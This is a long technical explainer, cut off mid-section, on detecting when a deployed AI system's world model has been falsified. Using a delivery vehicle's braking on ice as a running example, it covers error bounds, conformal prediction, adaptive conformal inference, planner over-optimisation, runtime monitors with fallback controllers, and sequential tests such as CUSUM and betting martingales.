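# Detecting that an AI system's world model is wrong, and acting safely until it is corrected

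## What it means for a deployed system's world model to be falsified

Many AI systems that act in the physical world, such as warehouse robots and self-driving cars, choose their actions by prediction. They keep a representation of their surroundings, called a world model, predict the result of each available action, and take the action with the best predicted result. Before release, the developer normally measures the model's prediction error and states a limit on it. After release, the surroundings may change (statisticians call a change in the process that produces the data a distribution shift), or they may turn out never to have matched the model. The stated limit then no longer holds, but the system keeps planning as before.

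A deployed system's world model is falsified when observations made in operation show that it is wrong. Any calculation that showed the system to be safe used that model, so an operator who learns that the model is wrong has lost the reason for leaving the system in control.

### World models, residuals and error bounds

Researchers have no agreed definition of a world model. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) starts with this problem, noting that people in reinforcement learning, video generation and robotics use the term for different things they build. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model for policymakers as a system that keeps a working picture of an environment and uses it to forecast how that environment will change.

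*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotics, gives a more exact definition. The model predicts how the parts of the environment that matter to the task will develop, given what has happened so far and, optionally, a planned sequence of actions. Leaving out rewards, it supplies p(z | h, a), a probability for each possible future z given the history h and the planned actions a. Here z can be anything from the pixels of a video to a single number such as a speed. This definition suits the question of falsification because it requires a prediction about the consequences of acting, which later observations can contradict.

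This section uses the example of a delivery vehicle driving along a city street at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Its world model predicts that full braking will decelerate it at 6 ± 1 m/s². At a constant deceleration a, a vehicle moving at speed v stops in a distance of v²/2a, which is 8.3 m at 6 m/s² and 10 m at 5 m/s². The planner uses the lowest predicted deceleration, so it leaves a gap of 10 m to any stationary obstacle (the example ignores reaction time to keep the arithmetic short). When the street is icy, full braking gives only 2 m/s², and the vehicle needs 25 m to stop.

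The residual is the difference between the prediction and the observation, here 2 − 6 = −4 m/s². The error bound is the stated limit on the residual, here ±1 m/s². How much we can conclude from a single residual outside the bound depends on the kind of bound.

A hard bound excludes some outcomes altogether. If the developer has stated that deceleration always lies between 5 and 7 m/s², one stop at 2 m/s² refutes the statement, provided that the measurement is sound. (That proviso matters in practice: a wheel-speed sensor on a locked, sliding wheel reads zero while the vehicle is still moving.)

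A single observation cannot falsify a probabilistic bound. Suppose the developer has stated that deceleration lies between 5 and 7 m/s² in at least 99% of stops, the form of bound that conformal prediction produces from past errors. This bound allows for about ten stops outside the range in 1,000, so a monitor that rejected the model at the first miss would almost certainly reject a sound one over that many stops. Only an excess of misses counts against the bound. If misses are independent, three in a row have a probability of at most one in a million, and most operators would stop believing the 99% figure well before a fourth. To falsify a probabilistic bound, the operator must therefore choose beforehand an acceptable probability of rejecting a correct model. Betting tests are one way to stay within that error rate while checking after every stop.

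The size of a miss matters if the developer has committed to a whole probability distribution, but not if the claim is only that 99% of measurements will fall within 1 m/s² of the prediction. That claim doesn't limit how far off the other 1% can be. A normal distribution with 99% of its mass within 1 m/s² of the prediction has a standard deviation of about 0.39 m/s², so a residual of −4 m/s² is more than ten standard deviations out. One such reading practically refutes the normal distribution, but the 99% claim might still be true.

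### Updating, novelty and reported uncertainty

A system that learns in operation constantly revises its estimates, but most revisions leave its model intact. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* distinguishes two things that change at very different rates: the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and the system's belief about the current state, which it updates by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. When the vehicle's camera detects a parked van that a tree had hidden, the system's belief changes a great deal without any change to the transition rule.

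Parameter estimates can also change without falsifying the model. If a heavy load reduces the average deceleration over the day's first stops to 5.4 m/s², the system can lower its central estimate from 6 to 5.4 and stay within the range its planner already guards against. But updating only shifts probability among the possibilities the developer put into the model. If the model allows no value below 5 m/s², repeated readings of 2 will push the estimate to 5 and keep it there, with growing confidence. The model is falsified when the true value is found to lie outside the entire range the model allows.

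Some developers deliberately widen the range of predictions a world model allows. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines a world model as a function that returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next for each state and action, where an ordinary model returns only one. Observations falsify such a model only if they are too improbable under every distribution it allows. An earlier draft by Dalrymple, writing as davidad, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, uses the same approach, which a commenter described as a convex set of models that "hopefully contains something pretty close to reality". A monitor checks whether it is still reasonable to hope that the set contains such a model.

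An input can also be unlike anything in the training data without any prediction having failed. If the vehicle turns onto a brick street for the first time, software that compares camera images with the training set may flag the street as unfamiliar, and slowing down would be sensible. But there is no residual until the vehicle brakes, and brick may well give the predicted 6 m/s². A wrong prediction on a familiar-looking input is more dangerous. Thin ice can look like wet asphalt, so the same software may not flag a street where the braking prediction is off by a factor of three. Gentle braking would not expose the error either, because a controller that commands 1 m/s² gets 1 m/s² on both ice and dry road. The shortfall appears only when it commands more than the ice can give. A lack of failed predictions is therefore weak evidence about the parts of a model that have not yet been tested.

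For this reason Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues for monitoring conditions as well as predictions. Engineers validate a vehicle under assumptions about visibility, sensors and road surface, and in Zou's view the deployed vehicle has to keep checking whether those assumptions hold and determining what follows if they do not. If an assumption fails, the error bound is no longer supported, although the predictions may still be correct.

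A model's predictions can also include its uncertainty. Suppose the vehicle's model widens its prediction on a frosty morning to 6 m/s², plus or minus 4. A stop at 2 m/s² falls just inside that range, so it does not falsify the model. A planner that uses the worst permitted value will have left 25 m, and the vehicle stops in time. This protection fails when the model is confident and wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that many machine-learning methods are prone to confident error in novel situations. A monitor that relied on the model's own uncertainty would tend to miss those cases. Developers cannot solve this by making every bound very wide. A range from 0 to 12 m/s² would hold in any winter, but its worst case is no braking at all, so no gap would be long enough.

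### A guarantee that holds inside the model

Dalrymple and colleagues argue in a position paper that safety-critical AI systems should have quantitative guarantees. Their scheme combines a world model, a safety specification that states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a probability bound showing that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model.

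For the delivery vehicle, the specification is that it never runs into a stationary obstacle. The model includes the claim that full braking gives at least 5 m/s² of deceleration. The proof shows that a vehicle moving at 10 m/s therefore stops within 10 m, which is the gap it keeps. Ice makes the braking claim false, so the conclusion no longer applies to the street, even though the proof is still valid.

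Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a verifier can take a world model's unreliability into account. This is one of their replies to the objection that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. In their calculation, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system stays safe for n steps in the model. The system then stays safe for n steps in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is because the proof applies for as long as the model is right, and the chance that the model is right at each step, given that it was right at all earlier steps, is at least 1 − ε. Multiplying these chances over n steps gives the bound.

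With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the result is about 37%. A vehicle that replans ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. For the result to be 99% after 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.00001. With ε = 0.001, the result stays at or above 99% for ten steps.

The 37% is a lower bound on the chance of staying safe, which may be much higher because a model can make many harmless errors. The multiplication is also valid only if ε is the probability of an error at a step given that the model has been right up to that point. If ε limits only the overall probability of an error at each step, the errors may fall on different steps in different runs, and the best general lower bound is 1 − nε, which is zero for these numbers.

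A deeper difficulty is that ε is an input to the formula, estimated under a particular set of conditions. On the icy street the braking prediction is wrong nearly every time, yet anyone who puts 0.001 into the formula still gets 37%. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that distribution shift will occur. They give the example of an autonomous vehicle that has driven a million miles safely. The failure rate inferred from those miles might no longer hold if human drivers grew used to such vehicles and began to drive more aggressively around them. Dalrymple and colleagues also respond more generally that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, and it is useful in practice because a program can check an explicit assumption.

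Testing a system before release does not remove its dependence on the world model if the tests take place inside that model. Zhang and colleagues describe a vehicle trained in a learned environment that understates the risk of skidding in rain. The vehicle may learn to drive too fast and still score well, because it is tested in the same flawed environment. Likewise, the delivery vehicle's 10 m gap would pass every trial in a simulator that assumes 6 m/s², plus or minus 1. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026), a response to Zhang and colleagues, therefore recommends real-world validation before deployment and safe behaviour when a system meets conditions that its learned environment left out, simplified or misrepresented. It does not explain how a system would recognise those conditions.

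### Proposals to monitor the model in operation

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the AI system at runtime for signs that the world model is inaccurate and disabling the system if they appear. Switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe, so they add that the system needs a trustworthy backup, suited to its domain, that can bring it to a safe state.

In their example of an autonomous vehicle, runtime monitors check whether the assumptions about the vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions for which its engineers designed it, still hold. Outside those conditions, the vehicle keeps to a smaller core specification, and the backup uses its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The weaker assumptions matter because a backup that also assumed 5 m/s² would fail on the ice like the planner it replaced. Dalrymple and colleagues also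 suggest deploying a system only for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

This proposal takes up a few paragraphs of a long paper, and no experiment supports it. The paper does not specify what counts as a sign of inaccuracy or how many false alarms an operator should tolerate.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, supports similar work through its Safeguarded AI programme. In the programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned for the work on human-computer interfaces to include checks, while a system runs, on whether new observations fit its world model, and above all whether they fit the propositions about the environment that a safety proof relies on. This emphasis usefully narrows what must be checked. The vehicle's proof relies on the braking model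 only for a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², so a stop at 8 m/s² would falsify the model's stated bound, but the proof would still hold.

The machine-learning work was meant to supply a backup policy that the system would switch to when verification of its high-performance policy failed. The backup would do the task less well but satisfy the safety specification in a wider variety of situations. Dalrymple wanted runtime checks even for a neural network that a verifier had already certified, because the deployment environment might diverge from the model in unforeseen ways.

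ARIA then called off the programme's selection of a dedicated machine-learning team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the capabilities the team would have built now seemed likely to arrive anyway. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into mathematical tooling.

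Monitoring remained after the change, in a slightly different form. Ammann lists it as defence in depth, with software that checks whether observations are consistent with the model of the environment and alerts people to possible safety-relevant anomalies. The description no longer specifically mentions the propositions in a proof. The backup now appears in the programme's applications, which may include automated systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, and one certificate for the behaviour of the whole system. A joint certificate has to establish more than three separate ones would, because a good monitor and a good backup can still fail together if the handover comes too late. However, ARIA's applications begin with cybersecurity, and physical control systems come later.

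### From the bound to restored authority

In the icy-street example, the developer sets the bound from past stops, and the planner uses it to set a gap of 10 m. In service, a runtime monitor compares each stop with the prediction. When the brakes give 2 m/s², the residual exceeds the bound, and an alarm follows after some detection delay. The vehicle covers the 10 m in about 1.1 seconds and reaches the obstacle at 7.7 m/s. It would need another 15 m to stop, so unless it has room to steer, even an instant alarm can help only with the next stop.

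The interim period lasts from the alarm until a corrected model returns to service. At the alarm, a simpler and better verified backup controller takes over control of speed and distance from the planner. It might limit the vehicle to 2 m/s, a speed from which the brakes can stop it within 1 m even on ice. This handover must happen before the fault is diagnosed. Once the vehicle is moving slowly or standing still, engineers or diagnostic software can work out whether ice, worn brakes or a faulty sensor produced the residual. Until they know, the system has to act in a way that is safe in all three cases.

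The developer then corrects the model, perhaps by adding a separate braking range for icy surfaces, and sets a new bound from fresh data. The planner regains its authority once the corrected model has passed tests on observations not used in the correction. This may happen in stages, first on dry streets and then on icy ones only after a winter's worth of braking data.

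## Putting error bounds on a learned model

Training gives a model a low average error on past data, but it doesn't provide a bound like the 1 m/s² on the delivery vehicle's braking error. The developer has to derive that bound separately, using an assumption about how errors on new inputs relate to the errors already measured. To interpret a violation of the bound, an operator needs to know which assumption the developer made.

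### Smoothness, Gaussian processes and ensembles

A developer can get a hard bound by assuming that the error changes with the inputs no faster than a known rate L (a Lipschitz constant). If a test gave an error e at one input, the error at distance d from that input is at most e + Ld. Suppose braking tests on a dry road at 10 m/s gave an error of 0.3 m/s², and the error changes by at most 0.1 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. At 14 m/s, the error is then at most 0.7 m/s². The bound holds only if L is large enough, and a finite set of tests can show only a minimum value for L. Distance also counts only the variables the model uses. If road temperature isn't one of them, an icy street at 10 m/s is at distance zero from the dry-road test, so the bound there is still 0.3 m/s².

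A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as a random draw from a family of functions with a specified smoothness. It uses the data to compute a mean and a standard deviation at every input, and the developer takes the mean plus or minus some multiple of the standard deviation as a confidence band. The band is narrow near past measurements and wide far from them, and it is valid if the chosen family and noise level suit the real function. With those settings fixed, the band's width depends only on where the measurements lie, not on their values, so adding badly mispredicted stops to the data still makes the band narrower.

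The third common method is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. This assumes that the models make different errors, but models trained only on dry roads may all make the same error on ice. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car entering a slippery zone, absent from the training data, that multiplied its speed by 1.5. The models' disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

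### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about the shape of the function or the quality of the model. In its most widely used form, split conformal prediction, the developer trains the model on one part of the data and sets aside n other examples as a calibration set. For each of these the developer computes a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the worse the prediction fits the outcome. For the vehicle, the score can be the absolute value of the residual. The developer then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank

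k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the accepted miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. This score, q, is the error bound, and the range for the next stop is the prediction plus or minus q.

With 99 calibration stops and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.7 m/s², the vehicle predicts a deceleration of 6 ± 0.7 m/s², and the next stop's deceleration has a 90% probability of falling in that range.

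The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the data would be equally probable in any order. Gibbs and Candès (2021) give the core of the proof in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. If every order is equally probable and there are no ties, the next stop's error, ranked together with the 99 old ones, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It lies within the bound exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. In general the probability is k/(n + 1). This is at least 1 − α and, as *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) states, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) when the scores are distinct.

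The calibration examples must be separate from the training data because a model usually makes smaller errors on data it was fitted to. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the simplest justification is to assume that the training data are independent of both the calibration data and the new case.

The proof does not require a good model, as *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) states explicitly. A poor model gets large scores and a wide bound, but the bound is still valid, so a bound that holds does not show that the model is good. Because validity does not depend on the model's quality, an excess of misses is evidence against exchangeability. It suggests that the vehicle is no longer working under the conditions in which the developer calibrated it.

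The amount of data limits how strong a claim the developer can make. A 99% bound requires at least 99 stops. With exactly 99, the rank is 99, so the bound is the largest error on record. For a 99.9% bound, the rank is 100, but there are only 99 errors, so the bound is infinite until the developer has at least 999 stops.

### What a marginal guarantee leaves open

Statisticians call this coverage marginal, meaning that the probability is an average over everything random in the procedure, including the choice of calibration stops. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) points out that a developer usually has only one calibration set and has to use it for every later prediction. Across sets of 99 calibration stops, coverage follows a beta distribution with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About one set in a hundred gives a bound that covers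 less than 82% of later stops. With 999 stops, the standard deviation falls below 1 percentage point.

The guarantee is also only for marginal coverage, which is averaged over all situations, so it is weakest for rare situations, which are often the dangerous ones. Suppose 1% of the vehicle's stops are on ice, both in the calibration data and in service. A 99% bound can then fail on every icy stop, leaving the vehicle unsafe on ice, if it holds on all the dry ones. Tests of overall coverage would not detect the problem, because the data are exchangeable and the bound still covers 99% of stops.

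If the developer can recognise the rare situation, a separate calibration set for it solves the problem, but a 99% bound on ice requires 99 icy stops. Letting the bound's width vary with the input also helps, though only partly. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) trains a second model to estimate the size and direction of the world model's errors in each state, and uses conformal prediction only to scale those estimates up or down. It also calibrates a region of familiar states and requires every plan to stay inside it. Scaled bounds tend to be wider where errors are larger, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

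### Bounds for whole trajectories

A planner normally has to predict several steps ahead. The vehicle might predict a pedestrian's position at each of the next 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, and its plan is safe only if the error bound holds at every step. A separate 90% bound for each step is not enough, because if misses at different steps were independent, all 20 bounds would hold together only 12% of the time.

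The simplest correction is a union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so a developer who will accept a 10% chance of any miss allows 0.5% at each of the 20 steps. The correction works however the errors are related, but it makes the error bounds wider than necessary when errors tend to occur together, as they do when a pedestrian who leaves the predicted path stays off it. It also needs more data, because at 0.5% per step the rank formula gives a finite bound only with at least 199 recorded paths.

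The alternative is to give each path a single score, the largest error at any point along it. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe this method as the standard starting point. With 99 recorded paths, there is a 90% probability that the error at every point on a new path will be no larger than the 90th smallest score. The planner then adds that score to its normal safety distance from the predicted position at every step.

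The drawback is that every step gets the same radius. Errors usually grow further into the future, so a radius large enough for the twentieth step is larger than necessary for the first. Binny and Dixit instead compute a separate threshold for each number of steps ahead. Each threshold has its own guarantee, and a guarantee covering all of them at once would again require a union bound. A developer can also divide each error by its typical size at that step before taking the maximum. This keeps the single guarantee for all steps, as long as the typical sizes are estimated from separate data.

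When each path gets a single score, only the paths need to be exchangeable. Successive moments of one drive resemble each other, so 99 drives of 20 steps can't be treated as 1,980 exchangeable examples. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) therefore calibrates a world model on whole trajectories and assumes only that the trajectories are exchangeable.

### Why exchangeability fails in closed loop

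All these guarantees assume the same conditions during calibration and use. A planner tends to break this assumption even if the road and the brakes never change, because its choices determine which predictions the model has to make.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, isolated this effect by using the same world model and the same 192 recorded transitions of a robot arm throughout. They drew calibration samples mainly from small movements and test samples mainly from large ones, for which the model's errors were larger. As they made the two samples less alike, the coverage of a nominal 90% bound fell from 90.2% to 81.6%, 69.0% and finally 55.0%.

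A known correction for this kind of failure is to weight each calibration error by the frequency of its state and action under the new policy divided by their frequency under the old one. Weighting brought coverage back to about 91% in the hardest case, but it reduced the effective sample size from 500 to about 73. When Mittal and Gupta capped the weights to limit this reduction, coverage dropped to 83.8%. The method requires the old data to include every kind of state and action the new policy uses. It also requires that the same action in the same state still has the same distribution of outcomes, so it would not help on an unexpectedly icy street, where the same braking command has a different result.

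A planner also tends to select plans whose results the model overestimates. The plan with the best predicted result may really be the best, or it may be the one the model overestimates most. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model" for this reason. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect for N plans that are almost equally good and whose prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The model then overestimates the chosen plan's result by about σ√(2 ln N), or 3.4σ for 300 plans.

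A 90% bound on such errors extends 1.64σ on either side. It holds for 90% of the candidates, but the chance that at least one of the 300 is overrated by more than the bound is 1 − 0.95³⁰⁰, which is practically 1. If the candidates are really equal, the planner picks the most overrated one. Similarly, Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) warn in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* that picking the smallest of several valid conformal ranges can invalidate the coverage guarantee.

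Experiments confirm that searching longer for a plan with a learned model can produce a worse plan, though it does not always. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran a planner that repeatedly samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes and samples new ones near those. On a task that required steering through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted outcome of the chosen plan kept improving. No score computed from the predictions could reliably separate the failing plans from the good ones. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner they tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, compared with at most 8% in the other six.

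Jia and colleagues also found a mixture of causes. On a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the planner's cost function separated successes from failures well when they applied it to real outcomes (0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) but hardly at all when they applied it to the model's predictions (0.54). On two other tasks, most failures came from the search, which had never tried an action that the model would have correctly rated as better. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports that every planner it tested overestimated its own plans by a similar amount, and finds no evidence that its gradient-based method exploited the model more than random sampling did. Selection does the most harm when the model's errors are large compared with the real differences between plans.

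Ordinary validation may not reveal this. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), which concerns learned rewards rather than learned dynamics, one reward model had an accuracy of 0.88 on held-out data, but its ranking of the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true ranking. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) attributes the new error to the planner if the model had already marked a plan's prediction as unreliable and the planner treated it as certain.

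Finally, other people and vehicles react to what the system does. Robot planners often assume that they don't, and *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) states that it makes this assumption to preserve coverage. In Binny and Dixit's simulations, the developer calibrates a bound while the vehicle drives without one. Once the vehicle starts to use the bound, it drives more cautiously, others respond, and the data change. This can make the bound far too narrow or far too wide. With three vehicles, a bound meant to miss 10% of the time missed 40.4% of the time. With two, a bound meant to miss 15% of the time missed only 0.3% of the time, and the vehicle was so cautious that it sometimes deadlocked.

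Binny and Dixit repeat the cycle of driving, collecting data and recalibrating until the bound stops changing. Their guarantee applies only once it has stopped, and in the three-vehicle case the bounds of one version of the method began to change again when they ran it for longer. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want each round to be safe, so they add a margin. If q is the bound measured under the present policy, the next policy must use a radius of at least q + β·D, where D is the size of the change in policy and β limits how strongly a pedestrian's path can respond to it. The value of β comes from a smoothness assumption, which brings back the difficulty of knowing L. In their simulation of a car and a pedestrian, coverage fell to almost zero with a single calibration but stayed at the 90% target with the margin. In a simulation with quadcopters, coverage with a single calibration did not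 collapse, probably because the other quadcopters had learned to fly among cautious neighbours and hardly changed their behaviour.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès proposed a method for data whose distribution changes in unknown ways. It replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working level αₜ that moves after each observation:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest outcome fell outside the bound (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit), and γ is a step size. The next bound is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of the recorded errors, so a lower αₜ gives a wider bound. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the values in the paper's experiments, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss cancels nine hits, so αₜ stays level only if one outcome in ten is a miss.

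For any sequence of data, the average miss rate over T steps differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT). If αₜ falls below 0, the bound becomes infinite, no miss is possible, and αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the bound is empty, every outcome is a miss, and αₜ falls. So αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The excess of misses over the expected number equals the total fall in αₜ divided by γ, so it is limited too. With the values above and α₁ = 0.1, the difference is at most 181/T, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and less than 2 after 10,000.

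This guarantee applies only to the average. Suppose the developer has recorded 99 errors, all below 1 m/s², and adds none after the vehicle moves permanently to icy streets. The bound misses 23 times in a row before αₜ falls below zero. After that it repeats a cycle in which it is infinite for nine stops and too narrow on the tenth. Long-run coverage is 90%, but no single bound is useful. Developers normally avoid this by adding new errors to the record. Gibbs and Candès, who tested the method on stock-market volatility, kept the last 1,250 trading days. For one of their stocks, the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the coverage of a bound with a fixed α fell below 90% in the 2008 financial crisis, while that of the adaptive bound stayed close to 90%.

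Later work mostly concerns the step size. A large step adapts quickly but makes the bound unstable. For example, one variant changes the bound q directly, by η(errₜ − α). With η = 0.1 m/s², a miss widens the bound by 0.09 m/s² and a hit narrows it by 0.01 m/s², so the bound takes 34 misses on ice to grow from 1 to 4 m/s². With η = 1 m/s², it takes only four, but on dry roads the bound then jumps by 0.9 m/s² after every ordinary miss.

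*Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) lists several answers to this, including combining many step sizes, shrinking the steps over time and treating the update as a feedback controller. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), removes the need to know the size of the shift in advance. However, *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes most existing methods as slow to adapt, and *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) analyses data that change abruptly at unknown times.

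Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, proved that part of the instability is unavoidable. They studied algorithms that must keep the miss rate over T predictions within κT^(−β) of its target on every possible sequence, where κ is a constant and a larger β is a stricter requirement. When the data are well behaved, such an algorithm can match the accuracy of split conformal prediction to within a constant factor, but only if β is at most 1/2. The original method with constant steps has β = 1, at the strict end. The limit arises because even a perfect 90% bound does not miss exactly 1,000 times in 10,000 predictions; the count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 30. An algorithm that must hold the count closer to 1,000 than that has to keep distorting its bounds to correct for chance.

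### When the bound absorbs the evidence

After enough icy stops, the delivery vehicle's adaptive bound has widened to ±4 m/s². The planner now leaves the 25 m that ice requires, and the vehicle stops safely. About 90% of stops fall inside the bound, so average coverage would look normal. But the model still predicts a braking deceleration of 6 m/s² on a street where the vehicle achieves only 2, and nobody has received an alarm. If the cause is worn brakes rather than ice, the vehicle will stay in service with a worsening fault.

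An adaptive bound's guarantee holds its miss rate near the target whatever the data, so its long-run number of misses carries almost no information about the model. A monitor should therefore count misses against a fixed bound. The system can easily keep an adaptive bound for the planner and the original bound for the monitor.

The widening can also serve as an alarm. With γ = 0.005, a fall in αₜ from 0.1 to 0.05 means that ten more misses than expected have occurred. On exchangeable data, αₜ varies around 0.1 with a standard deviation of roughly 0.015, so an alarm set at 0.05 would rarely be false, although a false alarm would eventually occur in a long deployment. The coverage theorem does not give the rate of false alarms.

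This alarm can miss slow changes. If the brakes wear gradually and the record of errors is rolling, the larger errors enter the record as they occur, so the bound grows month by month while αₜ stays near 0.1. A limit on the width of the bound, set in physical units at a point that matters for the task, is safer. For the delivery vehicle that limit is 1 m/s², beyond which the data no longer support the proof behind the 10 m gap at the stated miss rate.

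Two published systems already change their behaviour depending on the state of their error bound. The planner in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) tests whether recent errors still have the same distribution as the calibration errors. If the test rejects this, the planner switches from its calibrated bound to an adaptive one. Testing before switching is sensible because the adaptive bound can widen and hide the evidence that the errors have changed. A rejection could also trigger an alert to an operator or a transfer of control.

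Cao and Bansal's system does transfer control to a fallback policy. It applies adaptive conformal inference to the difference between the state the world model predicted and the state the robot then observed, which produces an error radius. The fallback takes over when the safety value of the worst state within that radius is too low. In the simulation with the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply as the car entered the zone, and the fallback steered the car clear of the obstacle it hit under the ensemble method. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method only reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety. They also note that the calibration data may not include the fallback's own actions, which would break exchangeability again.

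A cap on the radius keeps the search for a worst case from straying into states that make no physical sense. In a simulated robot-arm task, the cap was calibrated so that, with a probability of at least 95%, a new run stays within it for at least 90% of its steps. A monitor could also use the cap as an alarm, because if conditions have not changed, a run has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it on more than 10% of its steps. But for a vehicle that makes 20 trips a day, that could mean an average of one false alarm a day. An operator who checks after every trip would do better with a betting test, such as a conformal test martingale.

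## Deciding when repeated errors amount to falsification

A correct 95% bound misses one outcome in 20 on average, so the delivery vehicle should record about 50 misses over 1,000 stops. If the misses are independent, the count has a standard deviation of about 7, and counts from 36 to 64 are unremarkable. Seventy misses would be strong evidence against the bound, but a vehicle on an icy street needs to detect a wrong bound in far fewer than 1,000 stops.

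Testing more often produces more false alarms. Suppose an operator tests each batch of 1,000 stops separately and raises an alarm at 67 or more misses, which happens about 1% of the time when the bound is correct. Over 100 batches, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 63%. If the operator instead checks the running total of misses after every stop, and the alarm limit is always the same number of standard deviations above the expected count, the total is certain to cross the limit eventually, even when the model is correct.

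### CUSUM and two ways to limit false alarms

The statistician Ewan Page introduced CUSUM (cumulative sum) in 1954. It keeps a running score that rises with evidence of a change, falls with evidence against one, and never drops below zero. To detect a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 30%, the monitor adds ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79 to the score after a miss and subtracts 0.31 after a hit. Each adjustment is the logarithm of the outcome's probability at the higher miss rate divided by its probability at the lower one.

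While the bound holds, the score stays near zero because hits are much more common than misses. If the miss rate rises to 30%, the score increases by an average of 0.32 per stop. It then reaches the alarm threshold of 9.21 (ln 10,000) after about 28 stops, however long the vehicle has been driving.

The floor at zero allows this quick response, but it also guarantees an eventual false alarm, because the score keeps returning to zero and starting again until an unlucky run of misses pushes it over the limit. Designers therefore state an average run length, the mean number of observations before a false alarm. Here it is at least 10,000 stops, or 100 days for a vehicle that brakes 100 times a day.

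The alternative is to cap the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) that a monitor with a cap below 100% cannot also have a finite average run length. Some of its runs never end in a false alarm, so the average is infinite.

A monitor with a long average time to a false alarm can still raise many false alarms early. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) simulated a monitor designed to run for an average of one million observations before a false alarm. The simulated average was 1.125 million, but a quarter of the false alarms came before observation 320,000.

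The difference is large for a fleet. With 1,000 vehicles and an average run length of 10,000 stops per vehicle, the operator might get ten false alarms a day. If each vehicle's lifetime chance of a false alarm is instead capped at 1%, the operator can expect at most ten over the whole life of the fleet. The cap is much more attractive if every alarm hands control to a backup and takes a vehicle out of service, although it makes detection slower.

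### Betting tests and Ville's inequality

A betting test provides such a cap. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each stop, bets against the claim that the miss rate is at most 5%. One possible bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 4 after a miss and by 0.842 after a hit. At a miss rate of exactly 5%, the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, so the bet is fair. At a lower miss rate, the gambler loses on average. Statisticians call wealth that cannot grow in expectation a supermartingale, or a martingale if its expected value stays the same.

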